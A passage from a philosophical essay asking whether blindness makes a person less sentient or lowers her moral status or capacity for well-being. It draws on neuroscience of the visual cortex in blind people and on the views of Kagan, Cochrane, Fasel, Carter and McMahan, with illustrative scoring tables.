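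Evaluative richness concerns experiences that feel good or bad. An animal with rich evaluation weighs many considerations at once and responds to small differences in them. Birch and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. The rats put up with lower temperatures for sweeter solutions, so they were weighing a taste against a feeling of cold on something like a common scale. Iguanas and hermit crabs behaved similarly in comparable tests. Birch and colleagues add that such trade-offs may not strictly require conscious feeling.

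The bus driver makes the same kind of decision when she wonders whether fresh bread is worth a walk through sleet. She weighs the taste of the bread against the cold, her sore knee and the chance that the bakery has sold out, and she does this as finely as before. She used to check the weather by looking out of the window, and now she listens for sleet on the glass.

Blindness reduces perceptual richness in one sense, but it does not as such reduce evaluative richness, which depends on how many considerations a person can weigh and how finely she weighs them. A critic could object that evaluation draws on perception, so someone who perceives less has less to evaluate. This is partly true: the bus driver no longer enjoys the look of a garden or winces at a garish carpet. But she can often learn the same thing through another sense. She may no longer see that her daughter looks tired, but she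 can hear it in her voice. Blindness may even make a person more sensitive in one respect, since people blind from birth found milder heat and cold painful in the experiments by Slimani and colleagues. Some disabilities do dull pain or emotion directly, and they raise a different problem.

The remaining dimensions are how unified an animal's experience is at a moment, how connected it is over time, and how aware the animal is of itself. An adult who loses her sight still has one point of view, remembers last summer, plans for next week and knows who she is. Birch and colleagues designed the framework to compare species and did not have numerical measures for all five dimensions, so it cannot give her a score. But "less sentient" could mean several different things under the framework, and blindness makes only some of them true.

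Blindsight also shows why working sense organs are a poor guide to experience. People with this condition report that they are blind in part of their visual field, usually after damage to the brain's primary visual area, yet they can use visual information from that region to guide their actions. Their eyes work and their brains process what the eyes pick up, but on the standard interpretation they have no conscious experience of what they perceive in that region.

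### What the visual brain does in people born blind

Another argument for reduced consciousness assumes that the brain tissue used for sight lies idle in people born blind, but the evidence is strongly against this. *To see or not to see*, a paper on blindness and schizophrenia, reports that sighted people devote up to 35 per cent of the functioning of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to processing visual information. The argument is that if this tissue lay idle in someone born blind, they might have about a third less of the neocortex at work and so be less conscious.

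Sadato and colleagues, in *Activation of the Primary Visual Cortex by Braille Reading in Blind Subjects* (1996), scanned the brains of Braille readers who had gone blind early in life. Their visual cortex became more active when they had to tell patterns apart by touch, while in sighted volunteers doing touch tasks it became less active. Touch that required no discrimination did not activate the area in either group. Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to language much as the classical language areas do.

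Later work has extended both findings. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that hearing spoken words raised activity in early visual areas above resting levels in people born blind, but not in sighted people. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* reports that responses to language in blind people's visual cortex grow as the language becomes more complex.

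The effect extends beyond words. The review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes a brain region that responds to visual motion in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, volunteers learned to recognise shapes felt on the tongue, and only the blind volunteers showed responses in the visual cortex. The researchers doubted that mental pictures could explain this, since the blind volunteers had never seen anything.

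Activity in a brain region does not prove that the region contributes anything, because the activity might only reflect processing elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that blind people's visual cortex does contribute. *Crossmodal plasticity and hearing capabilities following blindness* reviews studies in which blind people whose visual cortex responded more strongly located sounds more accurately. When researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex of people born blind, the volunteers did worse at producing verbs, and most of their errors were errors of meaning.

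Other results are less encouraging. The paper on spoken words found that fine differences in meaning were hard to detect in the pattern of activity, and it left open what role early visual areas play in understanding language. In 2022 Edward Silson and colleagues reported in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting* on S, a person with longstanding low vision who can read both greatly magnified print and Braille. They again found that parts of S's visual cortex responded when Braille characters touched the finger, but disrupting those parts suggested that S did not need them to tell the characters apart. Because this is a single case and S has some sight, it is weak evidence about people who have never seen.

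Researchers also dispute how to describe the brain's adaptation to blindness. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that many blind people have remarkable abilities. Some Braille readers distinguish raised dots about 2.3 millimetres apart while reading an average of 7.5 characters a second, and some people use echoes to find their way around obstacles. But Makin and Krakauer doubt that a region of the brain takes on a wholly new job when its usual input is missing. They think it more likely that the brain strengthens existing connections and capacities. On their view, the visual cortex of a sighted person already has some capacity to handle touch and sound, and blindness brings it out.

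This dispute matters little for the question of sentience, because on either account the visual cortex of blind people is active. The experiments recorded brain activity and task performance, and neither shows how many experiences a person is having. A Braille reader's active visual cortex might add to her experience of touch, or might only help her recognise letters faster. The evidence defeats the argument that she must be less conscious because part of her brain is idle, but it does not establish that she is exactly as conscious as a sighted reader.

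### Neuron counts

Some writers have suggested an apparently simpler way to compare the welfare of different species, by counting the neurons, or nerve cells, in each animal's brain. Adam Shriver examined the proposal for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so on the strongest version of the proposal, a unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare.

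Defenders of neuron counts use them to compare species, but the same calculation can be applied within a species. Suppose someone wrongly treated all the visual tissue in a person born blind as missing. By the usual estimate, about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Counting 35 per cent of those as missing would subtract 5.6 billion and leave 80.4 billion, or about 93.5 per cent of the total. A toothache of intensity 6 would then count as 5.6. If the measure used only neurons in the cortex, the same toothache would count as 3.9, although the person felt as much pain as anyone else with a toothache of intensity 6.

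The subtraction is a mistake even on the measure's own terms. The 35 per cent is the share of the cortex's functioning that goes to vision in sighted people, not a count of cells that blind people lack. *Changes in peri-calcarine cortical thickness in blindsight* notes that researchers have found the primary visual cortex to be thicker in people blind from birth or early life than in sighted people. Thickness is not a neuron count either, so giving blind people extra weight would be just as wrong.

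Shriver's objections apply even when the neuron counts are right. The proposal assumes that more neurons mean more information processing, but processing also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. A measure that included them all might be more accurate, but nobody can yet measure them across a whole brain, so the proposal would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

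It is also not clear that more processing means more feeling. One argument for the proposal is that neurons produce intelligence, which gives a being moral weight. Shriver replies that most people would not dismiss the pain of a child or an elderly person because of a low score on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since someone who understands that a pain will soon be over can find it easier to bear.

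Another argument is that extra neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense good and bad experiences. Shriver reports mixed evidence for this. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in a particular region, while others link greater pain with less volume in areas associated with pain. Brain scanners cannot yet identify pain reliably in all conditions, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active cells. So although people born blind have a thicker visual cortex, we cannot infer from its thickness how much they suffer or enjoy, and the same would be true if it were thinner.

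Defenders of the proposal can still say that certain abilities need a minimum number of neurons, and Shriver agrees. Feeling pain, for instance, seems to require some representation of the body and some way of registering the pain's intensity. But needing a minimum number does not mean that the total matters beyond that minimum. Bees have very small brains but can recognise objects across different senses and engage in play. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to an animal's abilities, and it is better to test for them directly. People with far smaller brains than usual, such as the civil servant who was missing more than half the normal brain volume, show that the number is a poor guide in humans too.

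Shriver would still include neuron counts in a combined score, alongside direct evidence of abilities that matter to welfare, because they probably give some idea of how much information a brain can process at a given time. But processing capacity is at best an indirect guide to how much someone suffers. The blind woman's own account of her toothache is a better guide to how bad it is.

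## Whether equal status survives if sentience comes in degrees

On some theories of consciousness, losing a sense could make a person less sentient. Suppose those theories are right, and a sentience meter gives the blind woman 70 out of 100 and her sighted neighbour 80. Her moral status then depends on the rule for converting scores into status, and there are three main candidates.

1. The proportional rule: status is proportional to sentience, so a creature with half the score has half the status.
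2. The threshold rule: everyone who reaches a certain score has the same full status, and anyone below it has less.
3. The presence rule: any amount of sentience brings the same status as any other amount.

The proportional rule is the simplest scalar view. The threshold rule treats sentience as a range property, as Rawls treated moral personality, and the presence rule sets the threshold just above zero.

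The example now also includes a month-old infant who scores 30 and a grown dog who scores 40. No one has measured any of these scores, and a real infant might well score higher than a real dog. The numbers only illustrate how the rules work. The table sets the sighted neighbour's status at 1 and shows the results at two different thresholds.

| Individual | Score | Proportional rule | Threshold at 20 | Threshold at 50 | Presence rule |
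|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted adult | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blind adult | 70 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | Less than 1 | 1 |
| Infant | 30 | 0.375 | 1 | Less than 1 | 1 |

If status multiplies the weight of a creature's interests, under the proportional rule the blind woman's toothache of intensity 6 counts as 5.25, while a pain of 8 in the infant and a pain of 6 in the dog both count as 3. The other two rules give the blind woman the same status as her neighbour, unless someone sets the threshold between 70 and 80. That choice would need a reason, and it would also exclude every sighted person who scored 74.

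So the woman can have equal status even with a lower score. It is harder to say whether anyone has a good reason to prefer the rules that protect her, given what they imply for everyone else.

### Status in proportion to sentience

*For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* gives the simplest argument for starting from something like the proportional rule. Kagan calls it plausible that the features that make a creature matter morally come in degrees, and that a creature with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. He concludes that people have a higher status than animals and that some animals have a higher status than others. He opposes what he calls unitarianism, the view that everyone who matters at all has the same status. Singer's principle of equal consideration makes him a unitarian.

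Kagan is not a sentientist, because he thinks that agency (roughly, having preferences about how one's life goes) can also give a creature moral status. But a sentientist who accepts his two thoughts arrives at the proportional rule, or something close to it.

Kagan admits that his argument has awkward results. A being with capacities far beyond ours would have a higher status than any human, which he finds humbling but acceptable. On the meter, a creature that scored 100 would have a status of 1.25. He also accepts that some people with very severe intellectual disabilities would have a lower status, though he limits the reduction by giving weight to the fact that they could have been persons. He gives the most attention to what he calls the problem of normal variation. Ordinary adults differ in their psychological capacities, so by the same reasoning they should differ slightly in status.

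Normal variation also prevents the proportional rule from ranking sighted people as a group above blind people. If sighted adults vary, some will score 65, and the blind woman will rank above them, because the rule depends only on individual scores.

A sentientist who applies the rule to pain also risks counting the same difference twice. If being less sentient makes the woman's pains fainter, an injury that gives her neighbour a pain of 6 might give her a pain of 5.25. Multiplying that by her status of 0.875 gives about 4.6, even though 5.25 already reflects the fainter feeling. The multiplier makes more sense for rights that do not depend on how strongly someone feels at a given moment, such as the right not to be killed.

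A theorist could shrink the differences among adults by replacing the straight-line rule with a curved one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a curve on which status rises quickly at first and then flattens without ever becoming level. One formula with that shape divides a creature's score by the score plus 10. With the sighted adult's status again set at 1, the blind woman's rises to about 0.98, the dog's to 0.9 and the infant's to 0.84. This brings both the blind woman and the dog close to the sighted adult, so a smooth curve like this one can't combine a steep difference between people and animals with almost none among people.

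Kagan's first answer is that the differences among ordinary adults are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so people can justifiably ignore them in practice. This mostly satisfies him, though he knows it won't satisfy everyone. Ouyang (2024) points out in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that most people believe ordinary adults have equal status, which is a stronger belief than that we should act as if they do. A blind woman who learned that she counted for slightly less would have reason to feel insulted, even if everyone ignored the difference.

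### A few broad levels

Kagan therefore offers a second answer, which he calls practical realism. Moral rules are for agents with limited knowledge and motivation, so anyone working out which rules are correct should take those limits into account. He gives the rule against harming the innocent as a comparison. Harming an innocent person occasionally does more good than harm, but people are bad at recognising when. A rule consequentialist, who judges rules by the results of people following them, will therefore favour a simple prohibition with exceptions only for extreme cases.

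In the same way, people would make constant mistakes if they tried to sort creatures into a hundred grades of status. Kagan expects the correct rules to recognise only about half a dozen levels. As an illustration, he suggests one for persons and five for animals:

- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

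All ordinary adults would be on the top level, so the blind woman and her neighbour would have the same status. On the most ambitious reading of the theory, this equality is literally true, not just a convenient fiction.

Ouyang argues that practical realism makes a person's status depend on who is judging it. Suppose the minds of two men, Luka and Peter, differ slightly. Humans cannot reliably detect the difference, so under human rules both have a status of 1. An alien whose species can easily handle 100,000 levels of status gives Peter 1.1 and Luka 1. A doctor can save only one of them, and before adjusting for status, Luka's continued life is worth 1.05 and Peter's is worth 1. Under human rules those values stay the same, so the doctor should save Luka. Under the alien's rules Peter's value rises to 1.1, so the doctor should save Peter. If practical realism makes both sets of rules literally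 true, the doctor gets two conflicting answers.

Kagan could reply that a human doctor should follow human rules and an alien doctor alien ones, much as a lifeguard and a bystander have different duties to the same drowning swimmer. This removes the contradiction, but Peter's status would no longer be a fact about him alone, and as Ouyang notes, Kagan began by saying that status depends only on a creature's own properties.

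Ouyang's other objection is harder to answer. People may one day be able to measure psychological differences as finely as the alien does, and practical realism would then no longer give ordinary adults equal status. The blind woman and her neighbour would be equal only as long as nobody could measure the difference between them. Kagan's defenders might say that people with this ability would come to accept small differences in status, but Ouyang sees no good evidence that they would.

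Blindness is in one way harder for practical realism to handle than a poor memory. Small differences in memory are hard to judge, but a white cane is easy to see, so a rule that blind people count for a little less would be easy to follow. Human ignorance would not protect blind people from such a rule, so the size and kind of the difference would have to. Kagan would lower a human being's status only if that individual's psychological capacities clearly fell far short of those typical of adults, and losing her sight has not affected the woman's ability to plan, choose or understand what is happening to her.

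### Fasel, Cochrane and the dimmer switch

The legal scholar Raffael Fasel's *More Equal than Others* (2024) examines how the law could give rights to animals without weakening human equality. One chapter addresses the political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane, who holds that all sentient creatures have equal moral worth and should have certain basic legal rights. Fasel objects that sentience comes in degrees, because some creatures have more elaborate experiences than others, or more intense sensations and stronger interests. He argues that if rights rest on sentience, they will be unequal too, even among humans.

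Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, replies that this confuses several things that vary with one that does not. A gorilla's experience differs greatly from a goldfish's. Their interests probably differ in strength too, since a gorilla can look further ahead and so has more reason to want to keep living. But each has a stake in how its life goes, and Cochrane thinks a creature either has such a stake or does not. He sometimes uses "sentience" for phenomenal consciousness, but explains that he mainly means the capacity for valenced experience.

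The lamp comparison does not settle the matter, because two lamps can both be on while one is brighter, which is the point of Lee's comparison with mass. Cochrane sees this difficulty, and his better argument is that differences in degree of sentience may not affect moral status, because a property can give a creature its status without more of it giving the creature a higher status. He credits this argument to Zoltan Miklosi and M. Perry.

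When two people own a house together, both must agree to sell it, however small either one's share is. But the size of each share matters when they divide the money, just as, on Cochrane's view, the strength of a creature's interests matters when people have to decide whose interest comes first.

Kagan would ask why moral status should depend only on whether a being is sentient, and not on how sentient it is. Cochrane's answer comes from the American philosopher George Sher, who argued in *Me, You, Us* (2017) that being a distinct subject, with a private point of view on the world, is what matters. On this view, someone who is only half conscious, or awake but not at all clever, has "no less complete a subjectivity" than a brilliant and fully alert person, because her thoughts, though fewer or duller, are all her own.

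Drowsiness is a good test of Sher's claim. Suppose the sighted neighbour takes a cold remedy that lowers his score from 80 to 60 for an afternoon. Nobody thinks it is a quarter less wrong to rob or kill him that afternoon. A defender of the proportional rule can answer that status depends on his normal capacity, which the remedy doesn't change. But imagine a woman who has been that drowsy all her life. Most people would probably not think it less wrong to rob or kill her either, and Sher's view explains why. The same explanation applies to the blind woman, since her experience is just as much hers even though it has no colours in it.

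*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that the American philosopher Richard Arneson has objected to Sher that subjectivity also comes in degrees. If so, Sher has not found a property that is simply present or absent. The presence rule can survive this objection, because it requires only that the amount be irrelevant. But its defenders then have to show that the amount is irrelevant, and cannot just point out that a creature either has some or has none.

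Cochrane rejects moral agency as the basis of moral worth partly because people have it to different degrees. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Jorge Valadez accuses Cochrane of a double standard for not applying the same objection to sentience. The evidence Valadez cites is mostly about self-awareness. In one experiment, a bottlenose dolphin called Natua had to tell high sounds from low ones to earn food, and when the sounds became hard to distinguish, he pressed a button that let him skip to the next trial. Valadez takes this as a sign that Natua knew he was unsure. Most sentient animals probably cannot notice their own uncertainty, but they can still feel pain. The experiment therefore shows that animals differ in what they know about their own minds, but not that they differ in how much they can feel.

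Valadez also thinks there should be levels of moral status, but bases them on how vulnerable a creature is and what it needs in order to develop, without implying that some creatures are worth more. Valadez wrote about animals, but if the idea applied to people, the infant might well have the highest level, and a woman who has just lost her sight would have at least as strong a claim as her neighbour. These levels seem to reflect how much help creatures need more than how they rank, and Singer's principle of equal consideration already allows for giving more help to those who need it.

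Fasel maintains his position in *More Equal Than Others*, a reply to his critics that shares its main title with the book. He says it is still unsettled whether sentience is all or nothing. Cochrane could stipulate that the law should treat it as all or nothing, but Fasel thinks this would bring Cochrane's view close to Fasel's own proposal to assign rights by species. A later article, *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026), adds that theories like Cochrane's still proportion rights to the properties of individuals.

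The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Fasel wants a theory that reassures people who worry that animal rights will dilute human rights, and he describes Cochrane's argument as one of the most attractive for including animals. Sutherland (2026), in *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*, interprets Fasel as finding that argument philosophically plausible but unworkable in law. Scientific uncertainty about sentience may well make sentience a poor foundation for a constitution. The uncertainty weakens the moral argument much less, because if Sher is right about what matters, the blind woman and her neighbour are equals whether or not sentience comes in degrees.

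Fasel also points out that, on Cochrane's theory, an animal with a very complex mind could win a conflict over the right to life against a human being with a less complex one. This follows, because Cochrane lets stronger interests prevail. But the blind woman's interest in living is no weaker than her neighbour's, because on Cochrane's account that interest is stronger in creatures that can look ahead and make plans, and she does that as well as her neighbour.

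### The arbitrariness objection

Cochrane adds that even if he is wrong and the amount of sentience does matter, a threshold would secure equality. All creatures with enough sentience would be equals, and "enough" might mean being able to have interests of a certain kind, strength or duration. He concedes that choosing the threshold is a problem, but thinks it is worse for theories based on moral personhood, which involves many capacities, including empathy, moral reasoning and a sense of oneself over time. A theorist would have to choose which of these count and how much of each a person needs, rather than set a single threshold for sentience.

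Some critics object that even a single threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 20, a creature that scores 20 has full status and one that scores 19 does not, though the two are almost identical. Moving the threshold to 19 raises the same problem for a creature that scores 18. This arbitrariness objection applies to any theory that requires a minimum amount of something that comes in degrees.

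The usual reply is that the threshold is vague but not arbitrary. No exact height makes a person tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not. Likewise, it would be absurd to let three-year-olds vote or to make people wait until thirty, and the reasonable range for a voting age is fairly narrow. When it is unclear whether a creature has full status, people can err on the side of caution. Rawls and Carter, among others, have answered the objection in roughly this way.

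*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this appeal to vagueness for two reasons. First, a vague threshold still has unexplained boundaries. Suppose that status is unclear for scores from 15 to 25. A creature that scores 26 then clearly has full status, while one that scores 25 is a doubtful case. The difference between them is as small as before, and treating them differently is as hard to justify, so there are now two unexplained lines instead of one. Second, the stakes are too high for an unexplained choice. A parent can tell a child to come in when it gets dark without saying exactly when that is, but whether people may kill a creature or experiment on it is a much more serious matter.

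Comparing the threshold with other sharp changes also does not help. Water freezes at a particular temperature for physical reasons, and a student fails an exam by one mark because the examiners agreed on a pass mark. No law of nature fixes the line for moral status, and an agreement about who counts could easily favour whoever made it.

The paper concludes that thresholds are arbitrary but that theories of moral status need them. It therefore proposes that crossing a threshold should raise a creature's status only a little, and that any large difference in status should come from a large distance between two creatures on the scale. This is an unwelcome result for anyone who believes both that all people are equal and that people matter far more than animals. In the paper's example, the threshold is at 5 on a ten-point scale. A dolphin scores 4 and a three-year-old child is just above 5,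 so the child's status can be only slightly higher than the dolphin's. If the child and an adult are equals, the adult's status is also only slightly higher than the dolphin's. To put adults far above dolphins, a theorist would have to put them above small children as well.

The objection makes trouble for creatures near the line, but the blind woman is well above it. If the line is at 20, she is 50 points over, so there is no reasonable doubt about which side she is on. Arbitrariness is also less of a problem for the presence rule than it might seem. The paper argues that even a rule on which any amount is enough must explain where the first amount begins, which is hard to do for something as complicated as autonomy. But in a note it allows that the parts of a very basic property, such as consciousness, might fit together at a definite point. If sentience does begin that way, the presence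 rule has the least arbitrary line.

### Carter on respect

A different objection matters more to the woman. Someone might accept a threshold at 20 and still ask why a difference of ten points above it should count for nothing. The political philosopher Ian Carter has offered the best-known answer, which he calls opacity respect. He argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque, by refusing to measure how capable they are as agents.

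A polling clerk works in much this way. The clerk checks that a voter's name is on the register and gives her a ballot paper without asking her to explain the difference between the parties. Everyone knows that some voters understand politics better than others, but an official who tested them and gave the best informed two votes each would be insulting the rest, even if the test were accurate.

Carter (2021) stresses in *Basic Equality Revisited* that focusing on the range property is compatible with people differing within the range. He says that a person's moral or political status is, and ought to be, a social construction that depends on being within the range and not directly on the capacities that put someone there. This gives a reason to ignore the ten points even if they could be measured precisely. Kagan's protection weakens as measurement improves, but on Carter's view a perfect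 sentience meter would only make it easier to treat people disrespectfully.

Bus companies have to check that their drivers can see, and a critic has argued that Carter's idea would absurdly forbid many ordinary judgments of this kind. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by separating two versions of the view. On one, only the state has to treat citizens as opaque. On the other, individuals must do so too, but only about the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also ignore certain less basic ones. Neither version stops an employer from asking for an eye test.

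A sentientist cannot simply adopt Carter's answer, because it is about agents. The woman might reasonably resent an official who scored her powers of reasoning, but an infant or a dog cannot resent being assessed, and it is not clear that a vet disrespects a dog by working out how much it can feel. In medicine, finding out how much someone is suffering is often part of treating them properly. Carter's argument therefore supports equality among adults who can choose and reason, but equality for infants and dogs would need some other principle.

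Carter's rule has other difficulties. Before people can refuse to look further, they have to look far enough to see that someone is above the threshold. A short conversation is enough to show this for the blind woman, but it is harder to show for people who cannot communicate. Ouyang, who thinks that facts about moral status do not depend on anybody's mind, would presumably add that refusing to look does not change the facts. If the woman really did have a lower status, following Carter's rule would only mean politely not mentioning it. Carter has to reply that there is no such underlying fact, because status is something people owe one another rather than something they discover by measurement.

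### The price of including animals

A low threshold of 20 gives the blind woman, the infant and the dog equal status. Raising it to 50 excludes both the dog and the infant. No threshold could include the infant and exclude the dog, because the dog scores higher. If a real infant scored 45 and a real dog 40, a line at 42 would separate them, but according to the arbitrariness objection, no line can turn a five-point gap into a very large moral difference. The presence rule extends equal status even further. Arneson imagined a being that makes only three decisions in its life, one a decade, each to have lunch now. He was discussing rules based on agency, but a sentientist who holds the presence rule faces a similar case in a creature that feels one faint itch a year.

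According to Ouyang, Kagan's strongest argument against equal status for animals is about distribution. Many people think society should reduce inequality or give priority to the worst off. Most animals have much lower well-being than most humans, so if animals had equal status, people might have to spend most of their resources on improving animals' lives. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that animals have a lower status.

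Ouyang doubts that the feeling of absurdity is strong evidence. An ancient Chinese emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Powerful people tend to see arrangements that suit them as fair, and humans have more power over animals than any emperor had over his subjects. Animals also cannot petition or rebel, so this mistake is less likely to be corrected. Ouyang concedes that this does not prove that people should redistribute so much to animals. It does weaken the argument from absurdity, though someone who set aside every intuition that suits humans would have little left to test theories of moral status against.

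Cochrane accepts that humans would sometimes lose out to animals if his theory became law, and he regards this as a virtue. He points out that the law already restricts some entertainment and hunting to protect animals. Britain banned bear-baiting in 1835, and the United States has protected endangered species by law since 1973. Equal status also allows unequal treatment, as equal consideration did in Singer's earthquake example, so a rescuer may still have reason to save a person before a dog.

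Fasel would avoid these results by giving equal rights to all members of certain species, starting with human beings. The blind woman and the infant would then have equal rights, and the law could extend this approach to great apes without measuring any individual ape. Cochrane objects that species is no more morally important in itself than eye colour. He also thinks the plan would favour animals people already like, such as chimpanzees, over the chickens and pigs that suffer most. Fasel admits that some arbitrariness would remain, but says he is trying to make the law less arbitrary, not perfectly principled.

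A sentientist can also keep a low threshold for moral status and add a higher one for full moral status, based on something other than sentience. DeGrazia and Millum do something like this. Their grounds for strong rights against being sacrificed include a sense of one's own life as a continuing story. The blind woman has that sense as fully as her neighbour does, whatever her degree of sentience. A dog probably lacks it, and so does a month-old infant. Kagan would raise the infant's status because it will probably become a person, but on his view potential can only add to a status a creature already has, and he does not think it makes the infant the equal of an adult.

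## Whether blindness lowers well-being or the capacity for it

Some theorists tie moral status to the capacity for well-being, or how good or bad a life can be, rather than to the degree of sentience. On this view, a blind woman has the same moral status as her sighted neighbour only if blindness has not changed that capacity. Whether her life is actually going worse is a separate question.

Philosophers mostly discuss the capacity for well-being when they compare species. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* defines it as the distance between the highest and the lowest welfare a creature can have, which researchers often call its welfare range. If a human's welfare could go from −100 to +100 and a mouse's from −10 to +10, their welfare ranges would be 200 and 20. This difference might give the mouse a lower moral status, or the two might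 have equal status and the human would have more to gain and lose.

Whether blindness lowers the capacity for well-being depends largely on what we hold fixed when we ask how well a life can go. If we hold a crated pig's circumstances fixed, she can have only a bad life, but she could have a wonderful one if a god gave her freedom and a brilliant mind. Rethink Priorities counts only the variation that is normal for a species. By that rule a blind woman has the full human range because she is human, but the rule is meant for comparing species, such as pigs and chickens, and cannot show how one human compares with another. For individuals, it seems best to let luck and street design vary but hold the blindness itself fixed, since a cure that does not exist adds nothing to how well a blind person's life can go now.

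A welfare range also has a lower end. If people born blind could suffer worse pain than anyone else, their range would be wider, and a theorist who tied moral status to that range would have to give them a higher status than sighted people. Slimani and colleagues found that people born blind feel pain at milder temperatures, but did not test how bad their pain can get. The dispute about blindness therefore concerns the upper end, the best life a blind person can have.

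### Two passages by McMahan

In 1996, McMahan described two ways in which natural endowments affect people's lives. Some only make a good life easier or harder to reach. A man with an attractive face and a man without one may be capable of about the same level of well-being, but the attractive man will find many goods easier to get. Other endowments help to fix "the range of forms and levels of well-being" that a person can have. McMahan's first example of these was blindness from birth, where he mentioned the Alpine landscape, and he also mentioned people who cannot enjoy music.

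In 2009, McMahan wrote that people with merely physical disabilities have the same capacity for well-being as everyone else, though a disability may make it harder to reach the levels they are capable of. On this account, a physical disability affects well-being in the way an unattractive face does. If blindness is a physical disability, the two passages seem to conflict.

McMahan's passages agree if blind people miss a form of well-being but can still reach as high a level of well-being as sighted people. The Alpine example mentions only what blind people cannot experience, and a few pages later McMahan wrote that an individual's range of well-being depends on cognitive and emotional capacities, which blindness does not remove. He could instead reply that in 2009 he was thinking only of conditions such as paralysis, but this answer is weaker because he was contrasting physical disabilities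 with cognitive ones, and blindness is clearly not cognitive.

The reading also fits what McMahan says about disability. In 2009 he wrote that we call people with certain physical impairments disabled when the impairment makes it harder for them to achieve their potential for well-being. An animal's simple mind does not make it disabled, because the limit belongs to its nature. If blindness from birth lowered a person's capacity for well-being, it would be a limit of the same kind, and people born blind would not count as disabled, which McMahan is very unlikely to have meant.

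However, the reading creates a difficulty for another of McMahan's arguments. He held that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities have a lower capacity for well-being because they cannot have certain goods, including close relationships, achievement, knowledge and aesthetic appreciation. A critic can ask why missing a good lowers their capacity when missing the sight of mountains does not lower a blind person's. McMahan has to answer that blind people lack one way of having the good of aesthetic appreciation, not the good itself, since a blind woman can still be moved by a Schubert song. This is plausible, but it depends on counting music and landscape as one good instead of two.

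### The sum of goods and the best life

McMahan proposes comparing people's capacities for well-being by the highest level each could sustain in the most favourable conceivable surroundings, including those beyond present technology, with their nature and abilities unchanged. The blind woman would have every book in audio and Braille, a guide whenever she wanted one, and neighbours who spoke to her and not to her companion. The sighted man would have an equally accommodating world and could also see it. Whether his best life would be better than hers depends on how the goods in a life combine to determine its overall well-being.

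Suppose there are five kinds of enjoyment: music, stories, food, scented gardens and looking at things. Each is worth up to 10 points of well-being a week and takes ten hours to enjoy fully. A sighted man can enjoy all five, worth 50 points in total, while a blind woman can enjoy four, worth 40. But if they each have only 30 free hours a week, neither can fully enjoy more than three, and the best possible week is worth 30 points to both of them.

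The table extends the example to people who also lose hearing and smell, on the assumption that someone who cannot see or hear still reads stories in Braille and that losing smell spoils the enjoyment of both food and gardens.

| Senses lost | Kinds still open | Sum of the kinds | Best possible week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Sight | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| Sight and hearing | 3 | 30 | 30 |
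| Sight, hearing and smell | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If capacity is the sum of the kinds of good available, blindness lowers it by a fifth. A theorist who made moral status proportional to this sum would give a status of 0.8 to both the blind woman and a sighted man who cannot enjoy music. If capacity is the highest level of well-being a person can reach, blindness need not lower it. This second definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "capacity for well-being", since the sum includes more enjoyments than anyone has time for.

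The example also bears on a 2005 argument by McMahan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) sets out. He argued that if each disability were neutral on its own, all of them together would be neutral too, because there is no reason to think that combining them adds anything bad of its own. But someone with every disability would plainly be worse off than most people, and not only because of prejudice. He concluded that single disabilities are bad as well, and that their bad effects largely add up. In the table, though, losing sight takes away no points, and neither does losing hearing as well, but losing a third sense takes away 20. The encyclopedia gives a similar reply without numbers, that a person can do without several ways of getting a good, but eventually too few are left.

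The blind woman and the sighted man come out equal in the table because of the figures used. If looking at things were worth 15 points, his best week would be worth 35 and hers would still be worth 30. If they both had 50 free hours, his best week would be worth 50 and hers 40. Sight also enters into other pleasures, such as watching a film or seeing a friend smile. Someone who thinks the two capacities are equal therefore has to claim that a person without sight can fill her time with things as good as anything sight offers. That seems true for most of the goods people care about most, including friendship, work and conversation. It is less certain for a painter, whose best possible life might involve a great deal of looking at things.

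Even if their best possible weeks are equal, the blind woman may be less secure. Suppose the town's concerts stop and its library closes, so neither can enjoy music or stories. The man still has three kinds of enjoyment and can reach 30, but she has two and can reach only 20. Philosophers including David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch have discussed this as welfare security. Disabled people may be able to live as well as others but need more effort or luck, because they have fewer alternatives when something goes wrong. This affects how well her life is likely to go without lowering the highest well-being she can reach.

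### Three theories of well-being

The numbers were based on the assumption that certain enjoyments make a life better. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life better, and the effect of blindness on well-being depends on the theory.

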